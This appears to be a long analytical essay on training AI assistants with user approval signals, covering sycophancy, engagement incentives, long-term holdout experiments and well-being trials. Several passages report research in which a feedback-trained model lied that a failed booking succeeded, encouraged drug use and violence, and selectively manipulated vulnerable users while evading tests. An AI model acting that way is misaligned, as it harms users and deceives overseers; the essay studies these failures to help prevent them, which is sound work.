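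Even a proper cap protects only against faults that the main reward detects. If paid raters also enjoy flattery, a flattering reply scores well on both the main reward and user feedback. There is evidence that they sometimes do. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that training on raters' judgments may contribute to sycophancy and can teach models to mislead raters about factual and coding questions. The paper's own experiments also raise doubt about whether developers would notice the harm.

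### Approval as the wrong target

The most sceptical view rests on what training does with any reward that comes from a person:

1. Training strengthens whatever raises the reward, including behaviour that works by influencing the person who gives it. Williams and colleagues write that such systems are "inherently incentivized to influence the source of that signal by any means possible".
2. An assistant has many ways to influence that person. It can affect their mood, beliefs and wishes, and it controls some of what they know about its own work.
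3. So approval can rise without the person being any better served.
4. Waiting longer does not remove the problem, because the assistant also has longer to influence the verdict. A person who has come to depend on it may be satisfied with it for years.

Some people distrust user feedback without accepting the whole argument. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, but his reason was more modest: "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong."

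Williams and colleagues tested the first three steps with simulated users. They started with a small, safety-trained Llama model. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then trained the Llama model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations covered therapy-like talk, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics.

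Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged simulated users who wanted to use drugs or commit violence, because they rewarded encouragement. In the booking task, the tool returned an error that users could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

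In those runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy, so the researchers reran the therapy task with mixed groups of users. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful replies, the model learned to recognize those users and treated the others properly.

Behaviour like this is hard to spot. If 2% of conversations come from vulnerable users, an employee who reads 100 conversations at random has a 13% chance of seeing none of them. Standard tests did not help much either, because the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original for sycophancy or toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Filtering out bad conversations with another language model worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

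These results show that training can lead a model to exploit vulnerable users if such users exist and the model can recognize them. They do not show how common such users are. The descriptions of the vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, a clearer clue than most real conversations would give. But an assistant that remembers months of conversation may have plenty of clues.

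The experiments are also partly consistent with the long-term view. Williams and colleagues list short-sightedness as one reason for bad feedback, alongside a liking for validation, ignorance of what the assistant has done, and deliberate attempts to corrupt the feedback. Measuring over a longer period works best when the user eventually learns the truth. If an assistant lies about having booked a ticket, the traveller finds out at the airport, so a rating collected after the trip would punish the lie. A person whose assistant has agreed with a mistaken political opinion gets no such clear correction.

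### Principles and checked outcomes

Developers who reject approval as a training target need a replacement, and one option is a set of written principles. Anthropic introduced a well-known method for this, constitutional AI, in 2022. The model drafts a reply, criticizes it against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten versions. An AI model then compares pairs of replies and picks the one that better fits a principle. Those picks train a reward model, much as human raters' picks do in the classic method. Anthropic used this procedure to make its model less harmful but still used people's comparisons to measure helpfulness. When replies are compared only against a principle, a reply isn't rewarded just because a user enjoyed it.

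Another option is to reward outcomes that software can check. In the booking task, a program could look for the reservation in the airline's records and give no reward if it wasn't there, so the model could not raise its score by sounding confident. Such checks can have gaps, as Cursor found when its model learned to make invalid tool calls, but developers can repair a gap once they find it. A larger problem is that many requests have no outcome a program can look up. Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab, speaking on the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *Our Chatbot Friends and Lovers* (2026), wants people to judge AI by how well it improves human lives, an appealing standard that software cannot check against any record.

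Expert judgment lies between these two. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries to write rubrics, or lists of criteria, for judging long conversations. Stray (2023), in *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, proposes something similar for recommenders that choose material for intelligence analysts. A system tuned to analysts' engagement could bias first their analysis and then the collection of new intelligence, so Stray suggests having people evaluate the analytic quality of what the system recommends. The proposal concerns a recommender, not a chatbot, but it replaces engagement with a professional standard.

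A written principle doesn't train a model by itself. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and the April update was sycophantic anyway. OpenAI said it used signals such as thumbs-ups to teach its models how to apply the principles, which gave users a part in interpreting them. It later conceded that stating its goals was not enough without strong tests. If a developer uses an AI judge to apply the principles, some replies may score well with the judge while breaking a principle, much as some manipulation got past the filter in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

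A more basic reply is that somebody must choose the principles. Han and colleagues make this complaint about raters' guidelines, and it applies equally to a published constitution. In August 2025, OpenAI said that when someone asks, "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and help the person weigh the decision rather than give an answer. Many people would probably prefer an answer, and a person with a violent partner might be better off with one. OpenAI chose the rule itself because no check of outcomes can settle what it should be.

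Supporters of written principles can answer that the public can at least read a written rule and object to it, whereas nobody at Meta wrote a rule that its assistant should say goodbye more often. OpenAI has acknowledged that a single default can't suit the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025, and said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into its defaults. This would still rely on approval, but people would be approving a general rule, outside the conversation in which the assistant might be flattering them. That separation offers less protection if assistants gradually change what the public thinks a good assistant is. The reply therefore weakens the sceptical view without defeating it, because there is still a good case against letting approval decide each answer.

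### Subscriptions and advertising

Some critics would look first at how a company makes money. The Knight-Georgetown Institute finds that innovation in feeds is most promising outside the usual advertising model, because companies that sell attention often tie staff bonuses and promotions to growth in engagement. It contrasts these companies with services such as the dating app Hinge, where some users pay to reach a goal of their own. OpenAI made a similar argument for ChatGPT in August 2025, saying that people it helps will "decide to subscribe for the long haul".

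This example uses invented numbers to show how the incentives differ. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and 5% of subscribers leave each month. The average subscriber stays for 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 months and pays $400. If the company cuts departures to 4%, the average subscriber stays for 25 months and pays $500. Another hundred messages from the same subscriber bring the company no revenue and add to its computing bill. If the company instead earns one cent from advertisers for each message, those hundred messages bring in a dollar.

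| Source of income | The company earns more when | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | People keep paying | Dependence looks like loyalty |
| Advertising | People see more ads or respond to them | Needlessly long chats, or answers that favour advertisers |
| Payment by use | People or their programs send more work | The assistant does more work than the task needs |

A subscription removes one reason for a company to prolong a conversation but adds a strong reason to keep the customer. Companion apps show the risk, because a lonely person may keep paying whether the relationship comforts them or leaves them lonelier. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* describes how Replika and Nomi advertise AI soulmates and passionate relationships, then charge monthly for benefits such as a chatbot with a longer memory.

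The history of ChatGPT also counts against blaming advertising alone. ChatGPT had no ads in April 2025, when OpenAI released the flattering update, or that October, when the head of ChatGPT pointed staff to a target for daily users. Kevin Systrom, a co-founder of Instagram, was already accusing AI companies of trying to "juice engagement" with needless follow-up questions, as BusinessGhana's *AI chatbots are juicing engagement instead of being useful* reports. He offered no proof of the companies' motives. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* offers the simpler explanation that helpfulness is harder to measure than retention and less directly connected to quarterly earnings. The essay expects this of all software with users, however it makes money, but it infers which metrics the companies watch rather than documenting them.

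*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan) argues that the trouble with platforms goes deeper than any one company's incentives. Platforms assume that what people do reveals what they want, yet many people regret the time they spend. Even a company with ideal incentives could misjudge what its users want, and a subscription service will if it makes the same assumption.

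ChatGPT no longer fits neatly into either category. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, its advertising platform launched in February 2026 and has since reached 83 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, alongside income from subscriptions, business customers and developers who pay by use. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in early December that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday period and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales. These rates scale up a short period to a full year, so holiday shopping inflates the $3 billion figure.

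Even $3 billion a year in advertising income is less than $3 for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users. At the hypothetical price of $20 a month, one subscriber would bring in as much as 80 such users, so OpenAI still has good reason to turn free users into subscribers. But its advertising income has grown very quickly, and incentives can change. Brady and Finkel, who study political polarization, see a familiar pattern emerging in AI. They recall that Facebook's feed was chronological until 2009, when the company began sorting it by popularity.

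Advertising might also do harm that has little to do with engagement. *Are LLMs the Best That They Will Ever Be?*, from Asimov's Addendum, cites internal Meta documents showing that ads reduced the time people spent on Meta's platform by about 7%, and warns that assistants may start to recommend less relevant products. A company could catch flattery and still miss answers that are biased towards an advertiser. How a company is paid affects which of these failures is most likely, but under any of the business models it would still need another way to find out whether a satisfied, loyal user is better off.

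### The factual questions

Greene-Sanders (2026), writing for the Congressional Research Service, notes that much of what is known about people's interactions with chatbots comes from short-term studies or from the companies themselves. Several facts that would help decide between the three views are therefore still uncertain:

- **How often does harm become visible to the user within months?** The more often it does, as with a false booking, the stronger the case for longer experiments.
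- **Do people who depend on an assistant to their own cost say so when asked?** If they do, surveys can separate them from people who return because the assistant helps. Return visits alone cannot.
- **How much do assistants change what their users approve of?** If the effect is small, approval is a noisy but usable guide. If it is large, a company could get better ratings every year while serving people worse.
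- **Does a small weight on user signals stay small in its effects?** A limit on one round of training does not limit the total change over many rounds.
- **Can an AI judge with written principles resist manipulation better than users can?** The case for replacing approval depends heavily on this, since outcomes are often impossible to check.
- **How small a group of harmed users can a company or an outsider detect?** Keeping user signals under watch is a sound policy only if somebody can see the people it fails.

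## Whether long-term holdouts would reveal harm from an assistant

Feed companies have kept holdout groups for months or years, and some of the results contradicted those of shorter tests. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, the parts of the ranking formula that demote material such as clickbait and ad-heavy sites. After a month, according to Cunningham and colleagues, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than other users. A one-month test would have suggested that the quality terms reduced activity.

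YouTube saw a similar result when it lowered the ranking of videos that its software classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group.

Short tests can also show the right direction of an effect but misstate its size. In a 2018 Facebook experiment with a roughly chronological feed, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. The 2020 experiment, which averaged over three months, found a drop of 20%.

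All of these results concern activity, which a company records automatically. Well-being has been much harder to move. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare recent ranking changes, meant to promote "meaningful social interaction", with a group held back from them for six months. It found no difference in general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically shift such broad outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. A shift of 0.05 would move a person from the middle of the range to about the 52nd percentile.)

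Outside researchers have found similar results. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to re-rank the feeds of thousands of people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. Hostility between supporters of the two American parties fell by 0.03 standard deviations, and well-being did not change. Narrow outcomes change more readily. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but general well-being again stayed the same.

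The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) would require platforms to run continuous holdouts lasting 12 months or longer, publish the aggregate results and submit the experiments to an independent audit. Platforms would also have to disclose how they measure long-term value to users. This disclosure matters most for an assistant, because a company could meet the other requirements with a holdout that measured only return visits.

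### How many people a holdout needs

Facebook's finding of no difference is informative only if the survey was large enough to detect one. The standard formula for comparing the averages of two equal groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. For a difference of 0.05, n is 15.7 ÷ 0.0025, or about 6,300 people per group.

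Suppose an assistant harms 1% of its users by half a standard deviation each, a substantial harm, and doesn't affect the rest. The average falls by only 0.005 standard deviations, and n rises to about 628,000 per arm. The average effect is ten times smaller than in the first case, so the experiment must be a hundred times larger.

If Facebook's 100,000 respondents split evenly between the arms, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.018. The survey was therefore good evidence against a general decline in well-being, but it would probably have missed serious harm to one user in a hundred. Cunningham and colleagues similarly note that an average change of 1% across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them.

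A company can recover much of the lost sensitivity if it knows roughly which users are affected. The table assumes the same harm as before and a flagged group that includes every affected user.

| People analysed | Average effect among them | Number needed per arm | Users to enrol per arm to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 0.005 | 628,000 | 628,000 |
| A flagged 20% | 0.025 | 25,100 | 126,000 |
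| A flagged 5% | 0.1 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| Exactly the affected 1% | 0.5 | 63 | 6,300 |

Even a crude flag helps a great deal, and a company could build one from usage records. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Those users would be a sensible place for a company to start looking for dependence, although emotional use is not the same as harm.

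Subgroup analysis can mislead in two ways. If the assistant has no effect, a company that checks 20 unrelated groups at the 5% level still has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so it should name its groups before it sees the results. It should also define them by facts recorded before the experiment began, such as earlier use or loneliness. If one version of the assistant encourages longer chats, its "heavy users" will include people who would have been light users of the other version, so comparing heavy users across versions would mean comparing different kinds of people.

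Surveying the same people before and after also helps. If people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first cuts the required sample sizes to 36% of those in the table. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, which is enough for any of these designs, but getting them to answer is harder. If only 5% of users reply to a survey, getting 628,000 replies in each arm requires 12.6 million invitations.

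For some harms, a company could instead count cases in conversations. For example, OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. An experiment with about 616,000 people per arm would have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth rise in that rate. But people may confide more in a warmer assistant, which would raise the count even if no one became more ill.

### Trials of chatbots and well-being

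Randomized trials give some idea of how large an effect to expect, though most have lasted only a few weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the larger early trials, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

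The first version of the paper reported slightly less loneliness and dependence among voice users than among text users with the same daily use. That comparison has the second problem described above, because the assigned mode changed how much people used the chatbot: 4.4 minutes a day for text and 6.2 for the expressive voice. The revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

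In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. However, the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, and people who were already becoming isolated may have turned to the chatbot more. Everybody in the trial used it, so the results cannot show how users would have fared without it.

Two trials from 2026 varied whether people used AI. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while others carried on as usual. The people assigned to talk became lonelier and less satisfied with life, and they ate dinner alone more often. This is stronger evidence of causation than the pattern among heavy ChatGPT users, but people told to confide in a chatbot may react differently from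 people who choose to.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half for two weeks and the rest for one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to an AI. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

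Neither mood nor general well-being changed significantly, which suggests that a holdout should measure loneliness and contact with other people separately. The loneliness result is somewhat fragile. Zhao and colleagues planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 or more, and an estimate that barely reaches significance in a small trial is probably too large. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the others.

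A company deciding how to train its assistant needs to compare versions of it, and two further trials come closer to making that comparison. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a Llama model's internal activity to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

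At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of a conversation was about 6 points higher with the warm versions, and that gap grew over the month. Emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being, did not differ between warm and cold versions, with a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations. A company that measured only average emotional health would have found no sign of harm.

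*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people that varied how sycophantic the AI was. Those who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who had a neutral one. This difference of 0.20 standard deviations is large by the standards of feed experiments. The two groups spent the same amount of time with other people, so a holdout that recorded only social contact would have missed the difference in satisfaction.

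Chatbots built for mental health have had better results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports small improvements in students' loneliness and sense of belonging. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (2026), Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez gave half of 1,964 distressed Mexican women access to an app with a chatbot that used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. Over six months, their mental health improved by 0.29 standard deviations relative to the others. Whether an assistant helps or harms evidently depends on what it does and who uses it, which is another reason for a company to test its own product.

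### When loyal users are the ones who suffer

The mental-health app would have failed almost any test based on retention. In the first week, 82% of the women with access used it, but fewer than 10% were still using it at six months. The benefits lasted anyway, apparently because the women had learned better habits. Angelucci and colleagues also randomly gave some of the women six months of access instead of three. Those women used the app 39% more but did not benefit more.

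The trial of warm and cold models shows the opposite error. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of people came to like the assistant less while feeling sadder about leaving it, a pattern the researchers regard as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more would develop this pattern. The trial paid people to take part, so it could not measure who would have come back unprompted. But people given warm models expressed more interest in future AI companionship, and in a product they might well count as retained.

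Asking people which assistant they prefer doesn't solve the problem either. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

Long-term holdouts may be less informative for assistants than they were for feeds. At Facebook and YouTube, the longer experiment corrected the shorter one because activity eventually moved in the same direction as quality, presumably as people tired of clickbait. Dependence on an assistant may not wear off in the same way. If it doesn't, a year of retention data would only make the company more confident of its success.

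### How launch tests select for retention

Even if no user signal enters the training reward, choosing releases by who comes back can make an assistant more habit-forming.

Suppose engineers propose 100 small changes. Each one raises or lowers the assistant's usefulness by one step and, independently, raises or lowers how habit-forming it is by one step. Usefulness and habit raise retention equally. On average, 25 of the changes increase both, 25 reduce both, and the other 50 raise one and lower the other, leaving retention unchanged. If the company ships only the changes that raise retention, it ships the first 25. The assistant becomes 25 steps more useful and, without anyone intending it, 25 steps more habit-forming.

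A company that could test usefulness directly would ship 50 changes and gain 50 steps of usefulness. Half of those changes would make the assistant more habit-forming and half less, so on average it would be no more habit-forming than before.

Real launch tests select less efficiently than this. A week or two of data is noisy, and each test produces little more than a decision on whether to ship. The side effect will also be smaller if people come back mostly because the assistant is useful. But companies run many tests, and they all select in the same direction. In tests, users reportedly came back more often to the GPT-4o version that OpenAI released in April 2025, and Meta judged its AI characters by engagement over seven days.

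A long holdout can make the harm from an assistant worse if managers use it to set targets for daily use, as some feed teams do, because users' lasting dependence would count towards the target. To detect harm, a company needs a holdout whose main outcome is something other than use, and it should not reward teams for the retention figures.

### What to hold back

The simplest holdout for an assistant keeps a random group of users on last year's model. It needs no extra training, and it would show whether a year of updates had left people better or worse off overall, but not why. Besides having learned from users' reactions, the newer model may know more, write better code, refuse fewer reasonable requests and remember more. If people with the old model were less lonely, the reason might be that they found it less useful and went back to asking their friends.

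To isolate the effect of user signals, the company would have to train a second model in the same way as the main one, but give user signals no weight. Meta made a similar comparison between three Llama versions that weighted heart reactions differently, but it measured reactions and the quality of replies, not how people fared. The second model should receive as much helpfulness and safety training as the main model. Otherwise, a difference between them might come from that training rather than from user signals.

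The company must also choose each release of the twin without looking at retention. If both models go through the same launch tests, both may become more habit-forming, and comparing them would not reveal the change. Separating the effect of the reward from the effect of launch decisions would take four arms: one with both influences, one with neither, and one with each influence alone.

No company will leave a model unchanged for a year, so the experiment has to assign people to a training method rather than a particular model. Whenever the company releases a new main model, it also releases a new twin, and everyone stays in their original arm. Each twin should be built from the previous one. If the company started it from a model trained on thumbs-ups, or taught it to imitate such a model's replies, the thumbs-ups would indirectly influence the twin. Every release would need a second round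 of training and safety tests, which would be a serious expense for a company with several major updates a year and barely practical for a product like Cursor's, which can change every five hours.

A user who moves to the twin after a year may bring stored notes and old conversations, which can make the twin behave more like the model it replaced. Assigning people when they first open an account avoids this. But testing only new users is not enough, because Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, though minutes of use per day made no difference. The company should therefore run a separate comparison among established users and expect the difference between the arms to appear more slowly.

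Trials so far have found only modest effects from memory itself. Kirk and colleagues gave some people a model that could draw on their earlier chats, and it had no detectable effect on their health, though they saw it as slightly more of a friend. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from an assistant on five consecutive days. Their feelings of closeness to the assistant changed mainly through repeated contact, whether or not it remembered them. Five days, or even four weeks, is a short time to test a feature meant to build up knowledge of a person over years.

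Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 web addresses of AI services, including ChatGPT's competitors, but a company cannot block its customers from using rival assistants. If people in both arms do 30% of their chatting with another assistant, the difference between the arms may shrink by about 30%, and the experiment would then need about twice as many people to detect it (1 ÷ 0.7² ≈ 2). People who find the twin less agreeable may also leave. The company should keep them in the analysis and continue surveying them, since leaving may have benefited them.

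Survey dropout can easily distort the result. If 10% of one arm stop answering surveys and those people are half a standard deviation lonelier than the rest, that arm will appear 0.05 standard deviations less lonely than it is, an error as large as the effects under study. Even researchers who pay participants have trouble keeping them. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last, although the losses did not differ between the arms.

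An assistant is easier to test than a feed in one respect, because most conversations with it are private and the model one person uses has less influence on what people in the other arm of the experiment experience. When a platform changes what some people see in their feeds, it also changes what their friends respond to and what creators post, and an experiment that compares individual viewers misses those effects.

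### Whether it is fair to give some people a worse assistant

Any such experiment may give one group the worse assistant. With a twin trained without user signals, this is easier to defend than it sounds, because nobody knows beforehand which model is better for people, and everyone outside the experiment is already using the one trained on those signals. If the twin passes the same safety tests, people assigned to it face no obvious extra danger.

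A holdout on an old model is harder to justify, because it may withhold improvements the company knows to be important. OpenAI could not reasonably have kept a random group on the flattering version of GPT-4o for a year after withdrawing it from everyone else. Urgent safety fixes should go to both arms, even if they narrow the difference the experiment is meant to measure. The company also needs a rule, set in advance, for stopping early if serious harm appears. Checking the results frequently makes a false alarm more likely, so stopping at an early check should require stronger evidence.

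Consent is a harder problem. Kirk and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues asked people to agree before taking part, as university ethics rules generally require, whereas companies routinely run A/B tests without asking each user. Relying on volunteers would exclude some of the people who matter most. Participants in the deactivation trial had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who depended heavily on it might well have refused, but a company-wide holdout would include them.

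As a possible compromise, the company could assign people to models without individual consent, but only if both models are fit for general release. It would state publicly that the experiment is running and ask permission before surveying anyone about their mental health. The surveys would miss people who declined, but the company could at least compare how many declined in each arm and use records from before the experiment to check whether they were the users it had most reason to worry about.

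## Whether asking users what they want gives a better training signal

A long-term holdout can reveal that a training method harmed people, but only after the harm has happened. Stated-preference labels are meant to improve the training itself. Feed companies began using these labels because what people do on a platform can be a poor guide to what they want from it.

### Why feeds turned to surveys

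Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. In the second case, refilling the bowl makes things worse, whereas offering more salad would bother no one.

Their model gives each user two selves. System 1 acts on impulse, while system 2 looks ahead and knows what it wants from a visit. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1 and the user continues to the next item without making a decision. Otherwise, system 2 chooses whether to stay. After each item, with probability 1 − q, system 2 becomes satiated and gets no value from any later items.

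An average visit therefore contains 1/(1 − q) items that system 2 wanted, followed by p/(1 − p) items that the person looks at only because system 1 keeps going. If a wanted item is worth v, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere, then

net value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, and the platform tries two changes.

| | Wanted items | Extra items | Length of visit | Net value |
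|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before (q = 0.9, p = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More worthwhile content (q = 0.944) | 18 | 1 | 19 | 17 |
| More tempting content (p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |

An A/B test that counted items would score the two changes equally, although one nearly doubles the value of a visit and the other reduces it almost to zero. If the content became slightly more tempting, with 12 extra items per visit, the net value would be −2. A person who could foresee this would stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use the model to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly quit.

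The platform in this model lacks information that system 2 has, and the obvious way to get it is to ask.

In 2022, Milli and colleagues studied whether Twitter users' engagement differed from what they said they wanted. They showed people tweets from their own timelines, which Twitter had ranked by predicted engagement, and asked whether they wanted to see tweets of that type. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the answers were 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets, a shift from the median to about the 43rd percentile. Milli and colleagues also found that ranking by stated preferences would reduce angry and hostile political posts but might reinforce echo chambers, which suggests that even on a feed, some of what people ask for is agreement.

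### What surveys have done for feeds

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper already surveyed users about individual posts. Platforms usually ask a random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" Random sampling is an advantage because a small fraction of users often accounts for most of the likes, comments and reports.

The models that predict everyone else's answers are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model explained about 4% of the variation. A prediction that weak is close to useless for judging one particular post, but it is still useful for a feed, which chooses from a large pool of posts. If the answers follow a bell curve, the 10% of posts with the best predictions would average 0.35 standard deviations above the pool's average, at around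 the 64th percentile.

In 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political content. Views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. This is a good result for a question that doesn't mention accuracy, but the test was short and didn't measure whether people's beliefs changed. Several platforms also told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

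The quality of the signal depends heavily on how the survey is worded. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Most people also choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so asking whether something was "worth your time" hardly separates the fairly good from the very good. YouTube once addressed this with answers ranging from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

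A company can partly control the result of a survey by choosing its wording. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey made it look as if the public had asked for a decision Facebook already favoured, and it provided little independent evidence of what users wanted.

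### A thumbs-up is already a stated judgment

A user who gives a reply a thumbs-up is expressing an opinion of it, which is more informative than a click on a video. Assistants therefore started with part of the remedy for recommender feeds, which is to ask users what they want, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that this was not enough.

A proper survey would still improve on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings come mainly from users who choose to react, which is one source of the biases Meta found in its user signals. Surveying randomly chosen users about randomly chosen replies would avoid relying mainly on that group. A specific question would also help, because a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the reply solved the problem or just had a pleasant tone.

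Neither improvement corrects for users who are sincerely mistaken. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users know, through System 2, the average value of what the platform offers and need protection only from their own impulses. But a person who asks an assistant whether a contract is safe to sign does not know the value of the answer, and reflecting more carefully before rating it will not supply the missing legal knowledge.

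### Whether people prefer assistants that agree with them

The idea that training on user ratings makes assistants flatter people is several years old. Fortune (2026) quotes a 2024 Anthropic paper that called sycophancy "likely driven in part by human preference judgments favoring sycophantic responses". Later experiments mostly support this, though the preference for sycophancy looks weaker in some settings.

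Hall and Hart asked 438 people to choose a relationship problem they cared about and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated the person's view, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default settings. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees") that people enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed messages. The popular model had much the same effects as the validating chatbot.

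A developer could reasonably ask these people either whether they enjoyed the conversation or whether they learned something, but answers to the first question would therefore favour validation, while answers to the second would favour challenge. The second looks like the better training label, but people reported only that they felt they had learned, and an assistant could presumably be trained to produce that feeling too.

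*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., *Science*, 2026) reports the best-known experiments, which involved more than 2,400 people. Some read accounts of other people's conflicts and imagined themselves in them, while others discussed a conflict of their own with an AI. The sycophantic AI left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but also more eager to keep using it.

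The choice of comparison limits what the live study shows about flattery. According to the 2025 version of the paper, which reports 800 participants in this study, Cheng and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Neither version weighed the case on its merits. Participants may have preferred the first version partly because they disliked being condemned, whatever the facts. The sycophantic version was realistic, however, since commercial models endorsed users' actions about as often as it did.

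In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested the same small OpenAI model under four conditions. They told it to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, to flatter the user mildly, or to flatter strongly, and in the fourth condition they gave it no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to flatter strongly.

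Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions, and 198 others used one to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. But they rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ. With about 50 people per version in each study, a comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly half a standard deviation, so the studies could easily have missed a smaller preference for flattery.

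If the pattern holds, frankness lowers approval ratings more than extra flattery raises them. Training on these ratings would then be unlikely to make an ordinary assistant steadily more servile, but it would make it hard to keep a frank assistant frank.

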